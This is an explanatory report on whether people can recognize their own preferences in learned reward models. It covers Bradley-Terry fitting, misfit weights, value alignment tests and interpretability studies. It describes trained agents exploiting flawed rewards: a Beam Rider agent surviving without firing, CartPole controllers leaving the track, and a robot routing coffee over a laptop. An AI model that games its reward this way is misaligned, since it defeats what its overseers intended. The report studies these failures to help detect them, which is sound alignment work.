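# Can users recognize their own preferences in a learned reward model?

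## What a reward model learns and what it means to recognize oneself in it

A reward model is a function that scores the outputs or behavior of an AI system. Developers fit it to people's choices, ratings or demonstrations and then train a system to score well on it, so people don't have to judge every answer a chatbot gives or every movement a robot makes. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. One practical benefit, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), is that the reward model is a separate object that people can evaluate on its own.

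The natural evaluators of a reward model would be the people whose choices it was trained on. They would have to judge, from the properties the model responds to or the behavior it produces, whether it captures what they want, and often nobody else can. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) describes a setting in which a person and a machine work toward the same reward but "only the human knows the true reward function". An engineer can measure how well a reward model predicts the recorded choices, but that doesn't show what the person would want in situations that never came up.

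People give feedback on one range of outputs, and training then moves the system toward another, so the reward model often has to judge outputs unlike those it learned from. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists places where the reward model has to extrapolate: response styles, lengths, formats and loopholes that were rare in the feedback.

Collecting more feedback improves responses slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that, in a simplified setting where the true quality of each response is an independent draw from a bell curve, the possible gain in true quality grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling the gain therefore takes roughly the fourth power of the data, so matching twice the gain from a thousand comparisons would take about a trillion. The paper's experiments, which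 used a large reward model in place of human judges, closely fit the same curve. A developer who keeps training beyond the gain the data can support risks over-optimization, where the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality people wanted stalls or falls.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the learned reward as α times what people really find acceptable plus (1 − α) times a spurious feature, one that earned reward in the preference data but is not tied to acceptability in later use. The score looks accurate as long as the feature and acceptability are correlated. Training that favors high scores can break that correlation, and the paper gives a small example in which true acceptance falls even though the reward had looked predictive.

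### How choices become weights

The most common raw material is a pairwise choice. A person sees two answers, or two short clips of a robot, and picks one. To turn a pile of such picks into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

Here r(A) is the score of option A. Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp r(A) gives a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)), where the gap is r(A) − r(B), so only the difference between the two scores matters. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 4 gives 98%. Fitting means searching for the scores that make the recorded picks most probable. In practice, a computer minimizes the sum of −log P over all picks, where P is the probability of the option the person picked. *Aligning Large Language Models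 with Human Feedback* (2026) points out that this search generally has no unique answer, because several reward functions can fit the same picks equally well.

In the simplest case the score is a sum of weight times feature:

r(A) = w₁ × f₁(A) + w₂ × f₂(A) + …

A feature is a property of the option that the model responds to, such as the length of an answer or a robot's distance from a person. Its weight is a number that sets how much the feature raises or lowers the score. The features may be a handful of measurements that an engineer chose, or thousands of numbers that a language model computes from a text. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) start from 4,096 such numbers per option, none of which has a name, and try to find ten or fifteen nameable directions among them. A person can recognize a preference in a list of weights only if the features mean something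 to them.

When people compare trajectories, that is, sequences of states and actions such as one trip across a table, the usual method scores every step and assumes that people prefer the trajectory with the higher total. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, doubt that people choose this way. In their example, one clip shows a fast car heading straight for a brick wall and stops just before the crash, while another shows a fast car escaping the wall with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total because nothing bad has happened yet, but most viewers would presumably pick the second. In a grid-world task with human judges, Knox and colleagues predicted choices better with a formula based on how far each clip departs from the best available decisions. A person can thus choose carefully and consistently and still end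 up with the wrong reward model, because the formula that turned choices into scores misrepresented how people choose.

### A robot that carries coffee

A reward model can fit every choice in its data and still miss what the person cares about, as in this example simplified from *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026). A robot carries coffee across a table, and its reward model has three features: speed (in tens of centimeters per second), spilling (in milliliters) and whether the cup passes over a laptop (1 if it does, 0 if not). The owner compares forty pairs of routes, all while the laptop happens to be in another room.

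Suppose the fitted weights are +1 for speed, −2 for spilling and 0 for the laptop. Three of the forty comparisons then look like this:

| Route A | Route B | Owner picked | Score of A | Score of B | Probability of the owner's pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| speed 5, no spill | speed 3, no spill | A | 5 | 3 | 88% |
| speed 6, 3 ml spilled | speed 4, no spill | B | 0 | 4 | 98% |
| speed 5, 1 ml spilled | speed 2, no spill | A | 3 | 2 | 73% |

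The picked route has the higher score each time. If the same is true of the other thirty-seven comparisons, the model is perfect by the usual measure.

The laptop's weight of zero came about differently from the other two weights. Both routes in every pair had a laptop value of 0, so the laptop contributed nothing to any gap, and a weight of −1,000 or +1,000 would have given exactly the same probabilities. Many fitting procedures, including that of Wojtowicz and colleagues, add a small penalty for large weights, which sets a weight to zero when the data don't favor any value. The zero shows only that no pair tested the owner's preference about the laptop, but a reader of the list would take it to mean that the owner does not mind coffee above a laptop.

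Now the laptop is back in the middle of the table, and the robot can go over it at speed 6 or around it at speed 4, with no spill either way. The model scores these routes 6 and 4. It gives only an 88% probability that the owner prefers the route over the laptop, but the robot takes that route on every trip because a system trained to get the highest score always picks the top-scoring option. If the owner's real weight for the laptop is −10, the true scores are −4 and 4, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives a probability above 99.9% that the owner prefers the route around the laptop. This is a misfit model, meaning one that ranks some important options differently than the person whose choices produced it would.

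In the original version by Merker and colleagues, the person demonstrates the task by hand, concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and lets the path pass closer to the laptop on some runs than on others. The robot has plenty of variation to learn from but cannot tell whether the person was indifferent to the laptop or just busy with the cup. The same ambiguity appears in a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), where the robot steers the person's attention with questions about particular features. If the two routes in such a question agree on the features the person attends to, the robot learns nothing from the answer.

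### Four things to ask the owner

Researchers could use at least four different tasks to test whether the owner "recognizes" this model, and the tasks are easy to confuse.

Experimenters could run a recognition test, in which the owner must pick the model fit to their own choices from a set that includes foils. A foil is a wrong model shown alongside the right one, such as a neighbor's model or a deliberately altered copy. Experimenters could also test prediction by asking the owner which of two routes the model will score higher. They could ask for endorsement, where the owner says that the model or its behavior represents what they want, whether or not it does. Or they could test rejection by showing the owner a model that fits their choices poorly and seeing whether the owner rejects it.

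The coffee robot example shows how recognition, prediction, endorsement and rejection differ. An owner who dislikes puddles will probably recognize their own weights (+1, −2, 0) when shown them beside a neighbor's (+3, −0.5, 0). The laptop weight is still wrong, but the recognition test can't expose the error because both lists contain the same zero. Prediction takes only arithmetic. The model prefers the route over the laptop because 6 is more than 4, and an owner can answer every such question correctly without considering whether the model's preference is a good one. Endorsement is also easy, because the weights for speed and spilling look right and a zero is easy to overlook. Rejection is the hardest, because the owner has to notice that something is missing and think of laptops when there may be none in sight.

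Experiments in neighboring fields suggest that people can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) had people estimate New York apartment prices with help from a statistical model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but some participants also saw the model's formula, with its features and weights. Those who saw a formula with only two features were best at guessing what the model would predict. But participants who saw a formula were worse than the others at correcting the model when it badly overpriced apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. This disadvantage essentially disappeared when the experimenters pointed out that these apartments were unusual, so the extra detail had probably kept participants from noticing.

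People may also endorse one kind of explanation but reject more of an AI's errors when given another. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) gave people a simulated AI that judged whether plates of food were high in fat and explained its judgments with either similar plates or a list of ingredients. People who made the judgment themselves, with the AI's advice, caught more of its errors when they saw similar plates, but they trusted and preferred the ingredient lists. People who only had to predict the AI's decision preferred the similar plates, so results on the prediction task were no guide to results on the real decision. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), a study of explanations for an agent's behavior, users' satisfaction with the agent had almost no correlation with how many errors they made (−0.07), while their satisfaction with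 the practice session had a stronger negative correlation (−0.39).

None of these experiments involved the participant's own preferences. The price of an apartment and the fat in a meal have correct answers that anyone can look up, which made the experiments easy to score. There is no such answer when people look at a model of their own preferences.

### Assigned preferences and one's own

To score participants' judgments as correct or mistaken, an experimenter needs to know the right answers. One way is to use an assigned reward, which is a reward function the experimenter gives participants to adopt. In the user study for *Asking Smarter Questions*, twelve people taught a robot to carry coffee after the experimenters had told them to care about keeping the mug upright, staying close to the table, and staying away from the laptop and the human. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and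 Ben-Porat, 2025) also told participants the weights. Its participants coached a game-playing agent under a scoring rule of 4 points for a blue ball, 2 for a green one, −2 for a red one, −3 for stepping in lava and −0.1 for each step.

Participants in such a study compare a model with a rule they learned ten minutes earlier and can recite, so they aren't looking for their own preferences. The owner of the coffee robot has no such rule and may never have put their preference about the laptop into words. Even when a reward is assigned, people don't always interpret it quite as the experimenter intends. One of the twelve participants who taught a robot the coffee task was unsure how much to prioritize the feature the robot had asked about over the others, and another liked to balance the features personally.

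The tests that Sanneman and Shah propose have the same limit, even though they are motivated by the case where only the human knows the reward. Participants would describe in their own words how a robot decides, pick its features from a list and weight them, choose the best of several trajectories, and demonstrate the best behavior. Each test is scored by agreement with the robot's reward function. These are good measures of prediction, but a participant could get full marks on all of them and still find the reward appalling.

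The alternative is to fit a model to the participant's real choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues did this with moral dilemmas and movies. Each participant made twenty choices, and a program immediately fit a model to them. The participant then judged the model's summary of their tastes and one of its predictions against those of a rival model. The preferences in this design are genuine, but the experimenter no longer knows the right answers and has only two partial substitutes for them.

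The first substitute is the held-out choice, which the person made but which wasn't used to fit the model. If the model predicts held-out choices well, it has picked up something stable about the person. But held-out choices usually come from the same pool as the choices used for fitting. If the owner of the robot had set aside ten of the forty comparisons, the laptop would have been in another room in those too, and the model would have passed the test. People also contradict themselves sometimes, so a wrong prediction may reflect the person's inconsistency rather than an error in the model.

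Foils are the other substitute. The experimenter may not know whether the owner's model is right in every respect, but does know which model on the screen came from the owner's choices. A correct pick shows that the owner can tell this model from the foils, though how much that proves depends on which foils were used.

### One person's model and everybody's model

So far the coffee robot has had a single owner. Some research also models one person at a time. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026), for example, fits a separate Bradley–Terry model to each user's pairwise choices. For most reward models behind chatbots, however, developers pool the choices of many annotators, thousands in a large project, and fit one function to all of them. This "collapses heterogeneous preferences into a generic reward", according to *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference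 Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026).

For example, two owners both give speed a weight of +1, but the careful one gives each spilled milliliter −2 and the impatient one gives it 0. They compare a route at speed 6 that spills 2 ml with a route at speed 4 that spills nothing. The careful owner scores the routes 2 and 4, and the impatient owner scores them 6 and 4, so they prefer opposite routes, each with 88% probability. When their choices are pooled in equal numbers, each route is chosen half the time. The fitted model therefore gives both routes the same score, with a weight of −1 for spilling. Since both owners prefer one route to the other, neither should recognize their own preferences in the model.

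When a reward model pools choices from several people, its weights depend on how many choices each person supplied. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) remarks that a pooled reward model can behave like a hidden social welfare function, meaning a rule nobody openly chose for trading one person's wishes off against another's. A user who disagrees with such a model may have found an error in it, or other people's choices may have outweighed theirs. Most chatbot users contributed no choices, so a recognition test has no right answer for them. They can still predict the model's scores, and they can endorse or reject the model.

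Personal models would restore the recognition test, but ordinary use is slow to supply the data they need. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. The raters differed in stable ways, most of all in how much they rewarded length, but a median of six conversations per person was too few to estimate individual weights well. Adding personal information to a pooled model improved its prediction of held-out choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while using a stronger pooled model improved it by 1.11 points. Someone may fail to recognize a personal model built from so little data because it captures hardly any of their preferences.

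### False acceptance, and why endorsement cannot measure it

For safety, the most important error is approving a reward model that does not fit the user's preferences. The false acceptance rate is the share of poorly fitting models, or of changes that make a model worse, that people approve.

The study by Solomon and colleagues yields a false acceptance rate because its scoring rule was public. After each round of coaching, the agent changed, sometimes for the worse, and the participant accepted or rejected the change. When a change did not improve the agent across a set of eighteen boards, participants who had watched the old and new versions on the board they had just coached wrongly accepted it 58.0% of the time. Participants who had watched both versions on a board chosen to show the difference did so 27.3% of the time. The two groups were almost equally satisfied with the explanations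 (4.98 and 4.90), so a satisfaction survey would have missed the twofold difference in errors.

Take away the scoring rule, show each person only their own model, ask whether it represents them, and the rate is out of reach. Let m be the share of misfit models, t the share of good models that people approve and f the false acceptance rate. The survey measures

approval = (1 − m) × t + m × f

which is one number for three unknowns. Suppose 90% of people approve. Perhaps one model in ten is a misfit and people catch every one of them (m = 0.1, t = 1, f = 0). Or perhaps half the models are misfits and people say yes nine times out of ten to whatever they see (m = 0.5, t = 0.9, f = 0.9). Both stories produce the same 90%. In the second, approval carries no information, and no increase in the number of respondents would reveal it.

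Foils help because the experimenter knows which models are wrong and can count how many of them people approve. That count can mislead if the foils are poorly chosen. A neighbor's model may suit the owner, in which case approving it is not a mistake. An altered copy may be too easy to reject. If the experimenter flips the sign on spilling, so that the robot is rewarded for it, almost everyone will object. The experimenter could then report a false acceptance rate of zero, even though owners might still approve a robot that carries coffee over the laptop. To learn whether owners catch that error, the experimenter needs foils that go wrong where real reward models do, on features that the choices never tested.

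## What can be checked without asking the users: proofs and researchers' inspections

To make foils that fail where real reward models fail, an experimenter first has to find out where those failures occur. Researchers have learned a good deal about this without asking users. Some proved what choices and behavior can reveal about a reward function, and others looked inside reward models for errors.

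### Different rewards, same behavior

Two reward functions can look nothing alike and still make a robot do exactly the same thing. Doubling every reward, for instance, doesn't change which route scores highest. A less obvious case is potential shaping, which goes back to a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential. Then change the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′ like this:

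r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, explain why the change does not alter the ranking of all possible behaviors in any environment. Along a trajectory, the bonus for entering a state cancels the penalty for leaving it, so only the potential of the starting state remains, and the robot's behavior cannot affect where it started.

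Suppose the coffee robot starts in the kitchen and every trip ends at the owner's desk. It can cut through a meeting room or go around through the hall. The owner wants the coffee delivered without disturbing a meeting, so the reward is 3 for reaching the desk from the hall and 0 for every other step. Suppose also that γ is 1 and that the potential is 1 for the kitchen, 5 for the hall and 0 for the desk.

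| | Owner's reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen to hall | 0 | 0 + 5 − 1 = 4 |
| Hall to desk | 3 | 3 + 0 − 5 = −2 |
| Kitchen straight to desk | 0 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Whole trip by the hall | 3 | 2 |
| Whole trip through the meeting | 0 | −1 |

The hall route scores 3 points higher in both columns, so the robot takes it under either one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, both columns also give a 95% probability that an owner comparing whole trips would pick the hall. Yet the shaped column seems to reward the robot for entering the hall and penalize it for delivering the coffee. An owner who saw these numbers would probably reject the model, even though it produces the behavior they want.

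### Summed reward or regret

Whether the owner's choices can distinguish the two columns depends on how the owner judges short clips. Suppose one clip shows the robot going from kitchen to hall and another shows it going from hall to desk. An owner who judges by summing the rewards in the first column prefers the second clip, the delivery, by 3 to 0. The shaped column predicts that the owner prefers the first clip, by 4 to −2, so a few such comparisons would show which column fits this owner's choices.

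The alternative formula from Knox and colleagues uses regret, the reward lost in a clip compared with the best decisions available. Both clips show steps on the best trip, so neither has any regret, and the owner should be indifferent under both columns. Only the shortcut through the meeting has regret, and it is 3 in both columns, so this owner's choices can't show which column is theirs.

Knox and colleagues prove that judgments by regret can identify optimal behavior, even though regret may look like the less informative way to judge. If a person judges by regret, and the data contain every possible pair of clips infinitely often, the fitted reward function has the same optimal behavior as the person's own. The proof uses the fact that optimal clips have zero regret and all others have more, so the clips at the top of the person's ranking are exactly the optimal ones. Together, these clips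 show the best actions in every state.

There is no such guarantee when people judge by summed reward. In one of the paper's counterexamples, a robot can play safe for a reward of 0 or take a gamble that loses 10 half the time and wins a prize the other half. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. A person who always picks the clip with the higher sum ranks the win first, the safe choice second and the loss last in both cases, so their choices don't show whether the robot should gamble. A person who judges by regret ranks the win and the loss equally, above the safe choice if the prize is 11 and below it if the prize is 9.

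That counterexample requires a perfectly consistent person, since occasional inconsistency would reveal something about the size of the prize. Another counterexample holds even when choices are inconsistent. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. If 2 points are added to every step, the robot earns 1 point per step, and its best plan is never to reach the goal. But clips of equal length all gain the same amount, so the differences between their scores don't change, and neither do the Bradley–Terry probabilities. Knox and colleagues ran into this problem in their own experiments.

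Regret predicted the human judges' choices modestly better than summed reward did. Fifty people learned a delivery game with payoffs in dollars and made 1,812 choices between clips. On held-out choices, the average prediction error (the −log P that fitting minimizes) was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward, and 0.69 for a coin toss. Using regret also requires a stronger assumption about people, that they recognize good decisions when they see them. Both formulas led to near-optimal behavior with large samples, and regret did so more often with small ones.

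The guarantee covers behavior only in the environment the clips came from. It also requires every pair of clips, but the coffee robot's owner supplied only forty.

### A driver's test for robots

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, ask how few questions a person needs to find out whether a trained robot's values match their own. They have in mind a single short test that works for any robot, much like a driver's test. A robot should pass if its behavior is optimal under the person's reward function or, in a more tolerant version, if its total reward is within a fixed amount ε of the best possible in every state.

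In the simplest exam, the tester checks the robot's weights. For each decision, the tester takes the features of the option that is best under the person's reward, subtracts the features of a worse option, and checks whether the robot's weights give the difference a positive score. The coffee owner's real weights were +1 for speed, −2 for spilling and −10 for the laptop. Under these weights, going around the laptop at speed 4 is better than going over it at speed 6. The difference in features is −2 for speed, 0 for spilling and −1 for the laptop, so its score is −2 + 10 = 8. Under the fitted weights, which have a zero for the laptop, the score is −2, so the robot fails.

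One question thus exposes an error that forty comparisons did not rule out, but only someone who already knows about the −10 can write that question. Brown and colleagues openly assume this knowledge, since their exact guarantees are for a person who could write down their reward function. They also assume that the robot always acts to maximize a reward function of its own, and that this function is a weighted sum of features that the robot and the person share.

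Under those assumptions, a tester can verify alignment exactly from the robot's weights, its rewards for individual states, its estimates of long-run value or its preferences between trajectories. With k features, rewards for k well-chosen states are always enough. In a small grid world with a goal worth 50, plain ground at −1 and water at −50, the test consisted of two preference questions. One checked whether the robot preferred reaching the goal to wandering over more plain ground, and the other checked whether it preferred crossing plain ground to crossing water.

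Brown and colleagues also prove that two questions can be enough to verify a robot's alignment across an unlimited number of environments, as long as these share the same states and reward. The actions, physics and starting points may differ. By comparison, the number of questions needed to learn a robot's reward function grows with the logarithm of the number of states. But to ask the two questions, the tester has to be able to construct any environment and see everything the robot would do in it. A tester who can only ask what the robot would do in particular states can't verify alignment exactly, because a robot that answered correctly once might act differently the next time.

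Most people who supply choices have only implicit values, meaning they can compare two trajectories but cannot write down the formula. Brown and colleagues collect these people's comparisons, drop the redundant ones and use the rest as an exam. A robot passes if it prefers the same trajectory as the person in every pair. In a driving simulator, with a simulated person whose true reward they knew, the best exams classified every candidate correctly, and one of these needed only six of the 100 comparisons collected. Accuracy hardly improved beyond 50 comparisons. An initial pilot with real people's preferences produced an exam with 72% accuracy.

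Better data might close some of that gap, but the robot would still pass an exam made from the coffee owner's forty pairs, because none of those pairs covered the laptop.

### Why a close match can still mislead

Even researchers who define the true reward themselves have to decide how to grade a learned one. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, reviewed the measures commonly used for robots. Some compare the learned weights with the true ones, usually by the angle between the two vectors. Others measure how much of the person's reward the robot earns with the trajectory it chooses under the learned weights.

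In Wilde and Alonso-Mora's example, a person gives equal weight to a short path and a smooth one, 0.5 each. One estimate puts these weights at 0.4 and 0.6, and another at 0.6 and 0.4. Both estimates score 0.98 out of 1 when compared with the true weights by angle. On one trip, the path chosen under the first estimate scores 0.98 relative to the best path, and the path chosen under the second scores 0.92. When they move the destination, the second estimate does better, with a score of 1 against 0.95 for the first.

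Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that there is no limit to how badly either kind of measure can fail. Even a tiny nonzero angle between the learned and true weights can come with an arbitrarily large loss in reward. A robot using a learned reward may also perform almost perfectly in one environment but earn almost none of the possible reward in another. Such worst cases could be very rare, so the researchers also ran three robot tasks with random simulated users. The angle and the reward earned correlated at only 0.41 to 0.45 on average. Reward in one setting predicted reward in another fairly well for a robot serving drinks (0.80), but poorly for a navigating robot (0.44) and a simulated car (0.48).

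Users face the same difficulty as the researchers. If they read a list of weights and find it close to their own, they still have no assurance about the behavior, and watching one good drive gives them little assurance about the next. Wilde and Alonso-Mora also list predicting held-out choices, which works for real users, but they call it indirect.

### Early inspections of learned rewards

Instead of grading a reward model, researchers can also look at how it arrives at its scores. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) did this in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* and were, as far as they knew, the first to apply the tools for interpreting neural networks to reward functions. They used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect the output, and then tested their hunches with inputs made by hand.

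Michaud and colleagues trained one of their reward models on a grid world where an agent earns 1 point for covering a goal block. They trained it directly on the true reward, without noisy human judgments. The correct rule needs two successive images, since the first shows where the goal is and the second shows whether the agent is on it. But the saliency map showed that the model used almost nothing from the first image. The researchers guessed that it had learned a different rule: output 0 if a goal block is visible, and 1 if none is. When they erased the goal block, the model output nearly 1 although the agent hadn't reached a goal. With two goal blocks, it output nearly 0 although the agent had just reached one.

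An agent trained on this wrong rule earned almost the same true reward as one trained on the correct rule, even on boards with two goals, where the model's scores were badly off. Michaud and colleagues point out that the agent would fail if the world contained an object that removed all the goal blocks, because it would head for that object. They found a similar shortcut in the video game Seaquest, where the model mostly used the score display at the top of the screen and needed only to detect that the digits had changed.

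A saliency map highlights anything that affects the score, even if it doesn't affect behavior, as with potential shaping. It can also miss real errors, and Michaud and colleagues warn that their tools could give people a false sense of security.

Jenner and Gleave addressed the first weakness two years later. Before displaying a reward function, their program searches for the potential Φ that makes it simplest, meaning that it has as few nonzero rewards as possible or that its rewards change smoothly over time. This search could make the shaped column in the coffee example as simple as the owner's. When they scrambled a simple reward in grid worlds by shaping it, the program recovered something close to the original.

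Rewards learned from simulated preferences were harder to understand. In the grid worlds, they remained noisy and difficult to interpret even after simplification. In a task with a car on a hill, simplification made them clearly simpler but left some noise, which Jenner and Gleave think is mostly real error in the learned reward. If so, a person who saw noise in such a plot would mostly be seeing the model's mistakes. But Jenner and Gleave judged the plots themselves, so their results don't show how users would interpret them.

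### CartPole: the right behavior for the wrong reason

*Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (Kalra and Brown, 2023) provides the clearest case of an error that inspection revealed and ordinary testing did not. Kalra and Brown fitted reward models that were small decision trees. At each fork, a formula turns the current state into a probability of going left or right, and each end point, or leaf, holds a reward. Because the forks use probabilities, the tree can learn from pairwise choices by the same procedure as a neural network.

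Their first test was CartPole, a standard task in which a cart moves along a track while keeping a pole upright. The true rule gave 1 point for every time step with the pole within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the center. A program compared pairs of trajectories by this rule and recorded the better one, so the preferences were perfectly accurate and depended on both pole angle and cart position. The trajectories came from a cart moving at random for 200 steps. A randomly moving cart drops its pole long before it nears the end of the track, so the data contained a lot of information about angle and hardly any about position.

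The fitted tree had three forks and four leaves. Kalra and Brown plotted each fork's probabilities against angle and position and found that the routing depended almost entirely on the angle. Small angles led to a reward of 1, as they should, but no fork marked the limits of the track.

Kalra and Brown then trained controllers on the tree, on an ordinary neural network fitted to the same preferences, and on the true rule. They scored every controller by the true rule, out of a maximum of 200.

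| Reward used in training | Start near the center | Start at the edge of the track |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, average over all leaves | 190.9 | 8.8 |
| Tree, most likely leaf only | 200.0 | 7.7 |
| Neural network | 156.3 | 20.7 |
| True rule | 200.0 | 172.0 |

When the cart starts in its usual range, within 0.05 units of the center, the tree looks as good as the true rule. A controller balancing the pole there rarely needs to move the cart far, so the missing limit never matters. In the second test, the cart started between 2.35 and 2.45 units out, right at the limit. The controllers trained on learned rewards still balanced the pole, but they let the cart leave the permitted range and scored almost nothing. Kalra and Brown call this silent misalignment, by analogy with a software bug that produces no error message.

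The neural network had the same flaw, but Kalra and Brown found it only after they had trained a controller and started it at the edge of the track. With the tree, they could see the problem before training a controller. But they had a large advantage because they had written the true rule and knew the tree should include a limit on position. A reader who had never thought about the end of the track would see a sensible tree about pole angles, and could overlook the missing limit as easily as the laptop's zero weight.

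In two video games, the errors were visible in the tree as something wrong rather than something missing. In Beam Rider, where the player shoots enemy ships, the screen flashes yellow when an enemy explodes and also when the player loses a life. The tree gave a high reward to states just before a hit and a reward of 0 to the flash. Agents trained on this tree moved to one side of the screen and stayed alive without firing. In Breakout, the tree rewarded pictures with many bricks missing instead of the moment when the ball hits a brick. This reward worked well enough in play.

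Trees become less useful as tasks become harder. A tree with four levels of forks, fitted to a grid of handwritten digits from 0 to 9, was difficult to interpret. In the video games, Kalra and Brown got their best scores by averaging over all the leaves, which makes it impossible to trace a reward to a few decisions. They suggested extending the approach to the reward models behind chatbots, but the later work on language models described below used another technique.

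### Explanations tested on a stand-in

Automated explanations need automated tests. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, explain a reward function by showing two short trajectories that start in the same state, one that the agent took and one that it could have taken, each with its average reward. If a car gets 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving, a viewer can guess that the reward function penalizes swerving. A search program picks the pairs by six criteria, including that the trajectories are similar and that their rewards differ greatly.

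Wehner and colleagues tested these explanations on a neural network instead of a human. They used a simulation in which an agent rescues people and fights the fire in a burning building. The network received 46 measurements of each trajectory, such as the average distance to an object, and learned from 800 pairs to predict the rewards of new trajectories. Its predictions correlated with the actual rewards at 0.60 or less. The network learned far more from the best search program's pairs than from random pairs.

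This stand-in was meant to compare ways of generating explanations without the expense of testing people, and it can do that. But it is a poor guide to what people would learn. Few people would study 800 pairs. The network also hardly benefited from short examples, whereas people can take in only a few differences at once, as Wehner and colleagues note. More fundamentally, the network was doing the prediction task and had no preferences of its own, so it could not object to anything it learned about the reward.

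### Features that a language model names

Chatbot reward models are harder to inspect because thousands of unnamed numbers lie behind each score. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses such numbers as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary, in the hope that each item corresponds to one recognizable idea. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built one into a reward model called SARM. They trained the autoencoder on the numbers that the middle layer of Llama 3, Meta's open language model, produces as it reads text. They then removed the later layers and used 80,000 preference pairs to fit one weight per dictionary item, so the score is again a weighted sum of features.

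The dictionary is too large to label by hand, so GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, read the passages that activated each feature and wrote a description. A feature labeled as harmful advice has a weight of −0.000877, and one labeled as ethical considerations has a weight of +0.000706. When Zhang and colleagues changed the weight of one safety feature, scores for safe answers to risky questions rose and other scores barely moved, so the feature affects the score roughly as one would hope. The design did not reduce accuracy. On RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, SARM scored 73.6 and the next best model in the comparison scored 72.5.

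The feature labels are less reliable than the arithmetic. The passages that activate the "ethical considerations" feature include a stock offer to help with any other questions, and a mild bar joke activates the feature for derogatory and offensive content. A user who approves of ethical considerations would be approving of the label, while the feature itself might partly reward polite closing lines. The dictionary in the larger version also has 65,536 features, up to 192 of which contribute to a single score. That is sparse for a neural network, but still too much for anyone to check item by item against their own preferences.

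### What is in the feedback itself

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) got the list down to a readable length by examining the choices instead of the reward model. A language model turns each of two answers to the same prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A sparse autoencoder then learns to describe the difference between the two lists with 32 features, of which about four are active for any pair. Another language model names each feature, and a separate one applies the name to 300 new pairs. Movva and colleagues discard names that don't match the feature's activity, then use a regression to estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning when length is held constant.

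They applied this to seven public collections of feedback: LMArena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, a Reddit collection, PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tulu 3 mixture. They left out questions with objectively correct answers. The named features had an average accuracy of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a fine-tuned reward model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. By the paper's calculation, this short list of features captures 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, and 84% of what is predictable from the autoencoder's inputs.

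The strongest preference in LMArena, a website where visitors vote between chatbots, was against refusals, which lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Many of the refused requests were toxic, and voters chose the answer that complied. Movva and colleagues reversed the votes in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the result. This raised the model's accuracy on safety questions from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%) without harming its other abilities.

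The method is also relevant to the coffee robot's laptop, because Movva and colleagues separate the preferences a dataset could measure, given how its answers differ, from those people expressed. In PRISM, which used 21 language models, the answers differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage with a topic. In Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers with deliberately diverse values, and the answers differed more in content. A developer can run this part of the analysis before collecting votes to find out which preferences the votes can't reveal, but someone still has to read the list of measurable preferences and think of what is missing.

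People can find it hard to recognize even a correct feature as their own. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasized sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically center or left. Movva and colleagues concluded from the examples that sustainability was irrelevant to those conversations. An annotator who read "dislikes sustainability" in a summary of their choices might well deny it, and they would be right about their values even though the summary described their choices accurately. The denial would still be useful to a developer, because a reward model trained on these data could also penalize sustainability in answers to questions where it matters.

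Movva and colleagues checked their features in two ways that involved people. First, three outside machine-learning researchers rated 47 features that predicted preferences, and found all of them interpretable and 41 helpful. Second, they used short explanations that some Community Alignment annotators had written for their choices. A language model compared 5,000 of these explanations with the features active in the same pair, and 60.4% matched at least one, against 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. This is some evidence that the features overlap with the reasons people give, though it depends on the language model's matching. But the annotators were explaining single choices, and the researchers did not ask them whether the finished list, with its weights, described what they wanted.

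## Psychology experiments on whether people recognize their own judgment rules

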